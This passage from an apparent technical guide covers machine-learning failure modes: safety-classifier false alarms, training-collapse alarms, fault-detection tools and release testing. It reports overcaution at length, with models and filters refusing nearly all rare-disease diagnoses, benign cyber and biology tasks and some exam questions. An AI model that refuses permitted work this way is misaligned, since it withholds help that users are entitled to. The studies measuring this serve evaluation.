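Some refusals come from separate classifiers that developers run to read a request or a reply and block it if it looks dangerous. Retraining the model cannot fix a classifier's false alarms, so the team should first find out where a refusal came from. When a request is blocked, Anthropic's API typically returns an empty reply and a code that marks it as a refusal.

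Developers report low rates of false alarms. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its constitutional classifiers, which screen mainly for help with weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on ordinary traffic. In January 2026 it reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for a newer version. A low average rate can still include a complete block on a rare topic. If one request in 10,000 asks for the diagnosis of a rare disease, blocking all of them adds 0.01 percentage points to the overall refusal rate.

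In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 rare-disease cases (99.4%), each time with an empty reply. OpenAI's GPT-5 and two earlier Claude models refused none of the cases. On a medical licensing exam, Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions, mostly on basic science, and answered 96.6% of the rest correctly.

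They then repeated the 1,115 refused cases with a more neutral prompt, and 1,011 got the same refusal. The published refusal rates by source match the total from this second run. These rates range from 99.7% in a collection dominated by inherited metabolic disorders in children to 49% in one where the answered cases were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults. They tested several explanations, including the length of the symptom list and signs that the disease was fatal, but only the source of the case predicted refusal well.

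Filters against cyberattacks also block harmless requests. *GlobeBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict how a simulated environment will behave. Refusal rates were 80% for Claude Fable 5, 64% for Claude Opus 5, and 41% for both Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Cyberattack filters caused 99.4% of these refusals.

Details unrelated to danger can set off a safety filter. In *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 was given lists of forty digits. It refused none of the requests when the digits were run together, but 44% when the same digits were separated by spaces. When the researchers repeated some of the tests in November 2026, the refusals had disappeared, so a filter's measured refusal rate can go out of date within months.

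### Total refusal and refusal by topic

Total refusal seems to be rare outside experiments. In the audit of open models, no model refused much more than half of the harmless prompts on any of the four benchmarks. Some models in training experiments came closer, including the one that refused 96% of mathematics problems. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a published safety method called R2D raised Qwen3-8B's refusals of ordinary requests from 12% to 72%.

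Refusing only certain topics is much more common than refusing every request. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts in a test about social groups, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. In *BioFirewall* (2026), models screened biological sequences for danger. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37 of 100 harmless sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none.

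A model that over-refuses on one subject can be selective on another. *TenetBench* (2026) pairs 279 requests that conflict with professional codes of ethics with harmless counterparts. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 187 of the conflicting requests but only 7 of the harmless ones. Because a single over-refusal rate doesn't show how a model behaves on each subject, a team needs to measure refusals of both harmful and harmless requests for each sensitive topic.

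### How much refusal is acceptable

The argument for accepting many false alarms is that helping an attacker can be much worse than turning away an honest user. The same reasoning applies to choosing the threshold for a disease test. If helping one attacker is 100,000 times as bad as turning away one honest user, it is worth blocking any request with more than about a one in 100,000 chance of being harmful, and even a good filter will block mostly honest people. According to *GlobeBench*, Anthropic gives a similar reason, saying that its cyber filters keep a safety margin and can therefore also block benign work such as general IT administration.

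The opposing argument is that the margin is far too wide. Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that Fable 5's usefulness in medicine depends mainly on whether it answers, not on its ability. For 83% of the licensing questions it missed, all three other models answered correctly. A filter also prevents harm only if the attacker can't get the same help elsewhere, and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8 attempted every rare-disease case that Fable 5 blocked. A defender of the filter could reply that a stronger model may give an attacker more help than an older one, and that a diagnosis benchmark can't measure this difference.

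The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how much extra help an attacker would get, and much less about how to count refusals. They would also disagree less if false alarms caused honest users less trouble. According to Anthropic's documentation, Opus 4.8 answers when a filter blocks Fable 5, so a false alarm would be only a minor inconvenience. But Okonkwo and colleagues checked all 1,945 refusals they recorded through the API and found that Opus 4.8 had not answered in any of them.

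## Alarms during the run and tests before release

A training run produces more numbers than anyone can watch, so the team has to decide in advance which ones will prompt it to investigate. Most of the signals described so far suit only one kind of training. Classifiers have a more general test that needs only the model's predicted probabilities.

### A score for any classifier

The team runs the model on a fixed set of varied inputs and calculates

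score = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions.

For a yes-or-no prediction p, the entropy is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). It is 0 when the model is certain and 0.693 when p is 0.5. Here are three models:

| Model's output | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for half the inputs, 0.1 for the rest | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.9 for every input | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
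| 0.5 for every input | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

The first two models have the same average entropy, so monitoring entropy alone can't distinguish a confident model from a collapsed one. The score distinguishes them because it equals the mutual information between the input and a label drawn at random from the model's prediction. It requires no ground-truth labels and works for any number of classes.

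When positives are rare, even good classifiers have low scores. The ranking classifier from the section on rare positives gets 0.056 − 0.032 = 0.024 nats, while a classifier with constant output gets 0. Dividing the score by the entropy of the average prediction makes scores easier to compare across tasks. The ranking classifier then gets 0.43, and the first model in the table gets 0.53.

A model that responds only to the brightness of a scan can have a high score, so a high score does not mean that the outputs are right. A model can also score high while giving just one constant output for each of two groups of inputs. If the first model in the table outputs 0.9 for every daytime photograph and 0.1 for every night-time one, it scores 0.368 overall but 0 within each group. The team should therefore also calculate the score for each group.

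For a language model, the team can sort replies into a few kinds, such as each possible final answer, a refusal and "I don't know", and use the frequency of each kind as the prediction. This requires several samples per prompt. With only one, the average entropy is always zero, so answers picked at random would seem to depend on the prompt.

### One collapsed run, step by step

Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, describe a system for training coding agents and analyse a run that collapsed. The model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, and it trained on 449 programming tasks. The run lasted 29 steps:

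| Signal | Average over the first five steps | Average over the last five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 0.351 | 0.050 |
| Turns per task | 18.9 | 0.96 |
| Reply length in tokens | 12,170 | 2,276 |
| Entropy | 0.134 | 0.230 |
| KL term in the loss | 0.0046 | 0.130 |
| Agreement between generation and training | 0.995 | 0.970 |

One program generates the agent's replies and another trains the model, and each calculates the probability of every token. The agreement in the last row is the correlation between the two sets of probabilities, which should be close to 1.

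The collapse unfolded in this order:

1. **Step 17.** The agent took 9.0 turns per task, about half as many as at the start. Du and colleagues identify this as the point where learning stopped.
2. **Steps 17 to 25.** Turns fell from 9.0 to 1.0, reply length fell to a fifth and reward to a tenth.
3. **Step 21.** The agreement dropped below 0.95, and at step 22 it was 0.851.
4. **The last three steps.** In two of them, every group had zero variance. The KL term rose to 150 times its initial level, so the penalty dominated the updates.

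By the end, the agent had stopped calling its tools. In one late attempt it wrote its shell commands as text in the reply, so none of them ran.

Broken infrastructure can look much like collapse. In another of the team's runs, the validation reward fell from 0.556 to 0.150 because of faulty task setup, and only 60 of 172 attempts reached the grader. In a third run, all 1,024 attempts ended after one turn because the software couldn't read the model's tool calls. In the collapsed run, setup failures affected at most 1.6% of attempts between steps 17 and 28, so the team ruled them out as the cause. When an alarm fires, the team should first count the attempts that reached the grader and read a few transcripts.

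Among the alarms we can compare from the published figures, one on turns per task would have fired first. With a threshold of half the starting level, it would have fired by step 17, four steps before an alarm on agreement and 12 before the end of the run. An alarm for batches made up entirely of zero-variance groups would have fired only in the last three steps. A low-entropy alarm would not have fired on this trend, because entropy rose. It is easy to choose the best threshold once the outcome is known, so this run alone is weak evidence for using half the starting level in other runs.

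### How much warning to expect

Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training language models on a few GPUs, describes four failed runs of a search agent in which the number of turns rose sharply about 15 steps before the reward fell. Verma suggests a warning when the number of turns reaches 1.5 times its baseline. The coding agent's number of turns fell instead, so the alarm also needs a lower limit.

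A fixed upper limit can also stop a healthy run. In one of Du and colleagues' successful runs, turns per task grew from 46.6 to 83.1 while the agent's score on the SWE-bench Verified coding benchmark rose from 64.0% to 70.4%. A limit of 1.5 times the starting level, or 69.9 turns, would have stopped this run. Comparing each step with the average of the previous 20 or so steps would have allowed for the slow growth.

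Entropy thresholds have the same problem. Verma recommends a closer look when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps. The collapsed coding run started at 0.134, close to that threshold, so a threshold relative to the run's starting entropy makes more sense.

Combining signals can reduce false alarms. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026), agents in a text-based household game earned a bonus for predicting what they would see next. Many collapsed into predicting perfectly, using all 50 steps and completing no tasks. Wang's alarm fires when entropy has fallen, prediction accuracy is at least 95% and episodes last at least 95% of the maximum length.

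Wang set these thresholds on four collapsed runs and tested them on three others. In those three, the alarm fired 73, 53 and 13 steps before the collapse, and it gave at most one false alarm in 11 healthy runs. These results are encouraging, but with so few runs, the true detection rate could be as low as 37% and the true false-alarm rate as high as 36%, each at 95% confidence.

A larger test had worse results. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 failed training runs of various kinds with 200 similar healthy ones, allowing each monitor one false alarm per five healthy runs. A threshold on KL divergence caught the most failures, but only because KL divergence was also used to label 38 of the 100 runs as failures. The best of the other monitors, a decision-tree model based on statistics of the training curves, caught 41%.

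If ten of 100 runs are going to fail, a monitor with these rates catches about four of them and also flags 18 healthy runs, so only about one alarm in five is correct. An alarm this unreliable justifies inspecting a run but not stopping it automatically. The monitors use ordinary training logs, so the result does not show how well a measure of input dependence would work.

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) distinguishes detecting that a language model is stuck repeating itself from warning before the repetition starts, when there is still time to prevent it. By this distinction, an alarm at step 17 of the coding run would have been detection, because learning had already stopped. The paper recommends setting the alarm threshold in advance, at the error rate the monitor will have in use.

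### The alarms

Only two of the triggers below come from a study of training runs, and one of those is based on a single run. The others are rules of thumb, which a team should adjust using its own healthy runs.

| Signal | Cost | What it catches | What it misses | Trigger | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-dependence score, overall and by group | One pass over a few thousand inputs | Constant classifiers, including on one group | Outputs that depend on irrelevant features | Below 10% of its value at the last good checkpoint | Rule of thumb |
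| Held-out loss against the best constant | One labelled evaluation | Dead networks and long plateaus | Collapse on a small group | No better after twice the time the control run took to flatten | Rule of thumb |
| Spread and RankMe of embeddings | Embeddings of a few thousand inputs | Self-supervised networks that use one or a few vectors | Embeddings that vary for irrelevant reasons | Either falls below half its earlier value | Rule of thumb |
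| Share of the most common final answer across prompts | Almost none | Majority-vote collapse and fixed replies | Stock reasoning before varied answers | Twice its starting share | Rule of thumb |
| In-batch test of reasoning | Grows with the square of the number of prompts | Reasoning that ignores the prompt | Constant final answers | Below half its earlier value | Rule of thumb |
| Turns per task or reply length | Almost none | Agents that stop or loop, and shrinking or padded replies | Constant replies of normal length | Below 0.5 or above 1.5 times the recent average | Rule of thumb |
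| Share of groups in which every attempt fails | Almost none | Policies that no longer succeed at anything | Fixed replies that earn full reward | 10 points above its starting level for five steps | Rule of thumb |
| KL divergence from the starting model | One pass through that model | Drift towards a reply the starting model rarely gave | Collapse onto a reply it often gave | Above 0.5 | Rule of thumb |
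| Entropy | Almost none | Nearly identical replies to each prompt | Stock reasoning and random refusals | Below a quarter of its starting level for ten steps | Rule of thumb |
| Agreement between generation and training | Almost none if both programs store probabilities | Software mismatches and some collapses | Collapses in which the programs still agree | Below 0.95 | One collapsed run |
| Entropy, prediction accuracy and episode length together | Almost none | Agents that seek predictable situations | Collapses that shorten episodes | All three of Wang's conditions | Three held-out collapses |
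| Task completion against the null policy | An evaluation on held-out tasks | Rising reward without useful work | Collapse on a few kinds of task | No better in two evaluations in a row | Rule of thumb |
| Answer rate on known questions and harmless requests | A few hundred prompts | Excessive abstention and refusal | Topics missing from the prompts | 10 points below the starting model | Rule of thumb |

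No team needs all of these. A fraud classifier needs the first two, while a coding agent needs turns per task, failed groups and task completion.

The table counts only groups in which every attempt fails, because the total share of zero-variance groups can rise even in a healthy run. In Du and colleagues' successful run with the growing number of turns, that share rose from 44.7% to 51.4% because groups in which every attempt succeeded increased by more than groups in which every attempt failed decreased. An alarm on the total would have treated this improvement as a problem. A fixed reply that earns full reward also produces groups in which every attempt succeeds, so the team should check any rise in those groups against task completion.

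Rubruck and colleagues showed that healthy classifiers can also pass through a stage of constant output. The alarms on input dependence and loss should therefore stay off until the network has had time to leave that stage.

Checking more often causes more false alarms. If an alarm has a 1% chance of firing by mistake at each step, and the steps are independent, it will fire at least once in 99% of healthy runs of 500 steps. Requiring the alarm's condition to hold for several steps in a row helps, but less than it would if the steps were independent, because a noisy measurement often stays high or low for a while.

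### Choosing a checkpoint to return to

Verma treats low entropy alone as a warning rather than a reason to stop, because a model that is learning well can also become more certain. The warning leads only to a saved checkpoint and an inspection. The run stops if entropy is low, rewards within groups hardly vary and the held-out score has stopped improving. It also stops immediately after a numerical failure, such as a NaN loss.

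If the run has collapsed, the team has to decide how far back to go. The checkpoint with the highest reward can be a bad choice, as the slide-making agent showed. The last checkpoint before the reward fell may also be too late, because the agent's behavior may have changed earlier. A better procedure is as follows:

1. Find the first step at which any measure of behavior left its normal range.
2. Take the latest checkpoint before that step whose held-out score and input dependence were still normal.
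3. Read its outputs on a few dozen varied inputs.
4. Change the suspected cause before restarting. If the same signal moves again at about the same point, go back further or try a different fix.

In the coding run, turns per task had already halved by step 17, so a checkpoint from step 16 would probably be too late.

Going back to a point before the collapse matters because removing the cause may not repair the model. Wang tried training for 120 more steps, gradually reducing the bonus to zero, and, 70 steps after the collapse, removing the division by the standard deviation. None restored any success. When Wang phased out the bonus before performance began to decline, the agent finished with 40% success, compared with about 50% for ordinary training.

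However, a model that scores zero sometimes recovers. In another of Wang's experiments, a model with 8 billion weights trained on the prediction task through a separate loss instead of a bonus. With one random seed, it scored zero in three evaluations between steps 20 and 30, then recovered and reached about 72%. With another seed, it scored zero in 27 evaluations in a row. A team that has the resources can let the failed run continue for a while and also start a new run from the earlier checkpoint.

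The team must also have kept that checkpoint. Verma recommends keeping only the two newest checkpoints on the disk, so that it doesn't fill up, and copying them to other storage. Without those copies, the team might have only checkpoints saved after the collapse. If it saves a checkpoint every 10 steps and an alarm may fire up to 30 steps late, it needs at least the last four.

### Tools that look for training faults

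Several tools check a network automatically during training. Wardat, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *DeepDiagnosis*, built one that looks for eight symptoms. For example, it reports a dead layer when more than 70% of the layer's ReLUs output zero, and a vanishing gradient when the average size of the gradient falls below 10⁻⁷. They compared it with three other tools on 53 faulty models from sources such as GitHub and the programming forum Stack Overflow:

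| Tool | Faulty models detected | Correct symptom reported |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDiagnosis | 46 (87%) | 37 |
| DeepLocalize | 45 (85%) | 23 |
| UMLAUT | 26 (49%) | 17 |
| AutoTrainer | 24 (45%) | 8 |

On another 203 faulty models, DeepLocalize detected 94%, DeepDiagnosis 68% and UMLAUT 35%. These models came from AutoTrainer, so they were not an independent test of that tool. All these figures are for faulty models, so they don't give a false-alarm rate.

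One of the Stack Overflow models could only produce a constant output because its last layer had a single unit followed by a softmax. Softmax divides each unit's exponential by the sum of all the units' exponentials, so with one unit the result is 1 for every input. UMLAUT reported nothing. AutoTrainer reported dying ReLUs and tried several repairs, none of which worked. DeepLocalize found a numerical error in the right area, and DeepDiagnosis correctly recommended changing the last activation function. Comparing the outputs for two different inputs would also have revealed the fault.

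None of DeepDiagnosis's eight symptoms involves such a comparison. A classifier that has learned to predict the base rate for every input can have active units, ordinary weights and no numerical errors. The tool might report that the classifier's loss has stopped falling, but a good classifier's loss also stops falling once it has finished training.

Detecting that something is wrong is easier than identifying the cause. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, tested tools for identifying causes on a mixture of real and artificial faults. The best tool named, on average, 31% of the faults in the known fix (a recall of 0.31). When they also accepted other changes that repaired the model equally well, the best recall rose to 0.61. The language model GPT-4 reached 0.91 when given a description of the task and the faulty program, though its training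 data may have included some of the real faults. For repairs, trying random settings often worked better than AutoTrainer.

*DeepFD* (2022) reports that Amazon's SageMaker Debugger also has built-in rules for finding training faults, but gives no detection rate for them. For reinforcement learning, LEGO-RL's dashboard plots the share of groups that contain both successes and failures, why attempts ended, and the agreement between generation and training. Du and colleagues demonstrate it on a few failed runs, too few to estimate a detection rate.

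### Testing each group of inputs

Suppose the wildlife classifier from the first section is tested on 1,000 photographs that contain animals, 950 taken by day and 50 at night. If it detects animals in 90% of the daytime photographs and none of the night ones, its overall recall is 85.5%. Someone who sees only that figure may think the classifier is slightly weak and not notice that it fails on every night photograph.

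The groups should reflect how inputs differ in use, such as by camera, hospital, language, topic or type of task. The team can also look for groups that nobody thought of by clustering the inputs and finding clusters where the output hardly varies. Such a cluster is not necessarily a failure, because all its inputs may have the same correct answer. Labeling a few dozen of them will usually show whether they do.

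The test should use the whole deployed system, including its threshold, prompt format and safety filters. Verma warns that every tool call fails if the serving software expects a different format from the one used in training, even though the model is sound. To the user, this looks the same as an agent that has learned to do nothing.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Kang and colleagues found that a model's outputs tend to drift towards the best constant output as inputs become less familiar, so a system that passes tests on familiar inputs can still give nearly constant outputs on new ones. Whether this drift is useful depends on the constant.

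Drift toward a constant output is useful when the constant is a safe choice. In one scoring scheme, that choice was declining to answer, so the drift made the model more cautious. The drift can also help detect unfamiliar inputs. With balanced classes, the best constant output gives every class the same probability, so a low top probability suggests that the input is unfamiliar.

The same drift can be dangerous when positives are rare. If 1% of patients are sick, the best constant output is a 99% probability of "healthy". The model may then confidently label a scan from an unfamiliar machine "healthy", and a check for low confidence will not flag it.

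Adding an option to decline may not fix this. With the same scores of 1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, always answering "healthy" scores 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 4 = 0.95 on average. Declining becomes the best constant only if missing a sick patient loses more than 99 points. Alternatively, the class weights from the section on rare positives can move the best constant to 0.5, and cases with outputs near 0.5 can then go to a doctor.

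To test for this, the team can collect sets of inputs that differ more and more from the training data, such as scans from newer machines and other hospitals, and calculate the input-dependence score for each set. If the score falls close to zero on inputs that the system will meet in use, the team should send those inputs elsewhere or train on examples of them. The team can't rely on the drift as a safety mechanism, because it is only a tendency and has the exceptions described in the first section.

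### How many cases a test needs

If a classifier finds none of n positives, its true recall may still be above zero. The highest recall r that is consistent with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Positives tested, none found | Highest plausible recall |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For larger samples this is close to 3/n. At a base rate of 1%, a random sample needs about 30,000 cases to include 300 positives. Since recall depends only on positives, collecting them separately usually takes less work.

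Much smaller samples are enough to reveal a severe failure. A classifier with a true recall of 80% would miss five positives in a row only 0.03% of the time. If it were tested on 50 groups with five positives each, the chance of it missing all five in at least one group would still be only 1.6%. A team can therefore screen many small groups for total collapse, then collect more cases for any group whose result looks suspicious.

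Showing that a classifier works well on a group takes more cases, as with the questions used to test abstention. To show that its recall on the group is above 80%, the classifier needs 14 hits out of 14. By the same arithmetic, if a model refuses none of 30 harmless requests on a topic, its true refusal rate on that topic could still be as high as 9.5%.

These calculations assume independent cases. Ten scans of one patient, or ten replies to one prompt, give less information than ten separate cases. Small tests also make comparisons between models unreliable. Verma reports that the ranking of several systems changed when an evaluation grew from 36 samples to 500. For a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 samples and 2 with 500.

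### What a reviewer should ask for

Before approving a release, a reviewer should ask the team for:

1. **The scores of constant outputs** on every metric and training reward, calculated with the code that the team actually used.
2. **The input-dependence score**, overall and for each group, with the raw outputs for a few dozen varied inputs.
3. **Counts for each group**, such as "0 of 10 found", with confidence limits. A percentage alone hides the sample size.
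4. **Results for both kinds of error.** These include harmful and harmless requests, tasks that need a change and tasks that don't, and questions the model knows and doesn't know. If the model can abstain, the reviewer also needs its accuracy when it has to answer.
5. **Results on unfamiliar inputs**, with a statement of the best constant output and what would happen to a user who received it.
6. **The alarm record.** It should list the thresholds that the team set before the run, every alarm that fired and what the team did about it. It should also explain how the team chose the final checkpoint.
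7. **An end-to-end test** of the system in the form that users will receive.
8. **The number of runs that failed.** In Wang's experiments with the 8-billion-weight model, two of three seeds collapsed under the same recipe. If the released model is the one success out of three attempts, the next retraining may well collapse, and the team will need to repeat all these tests.
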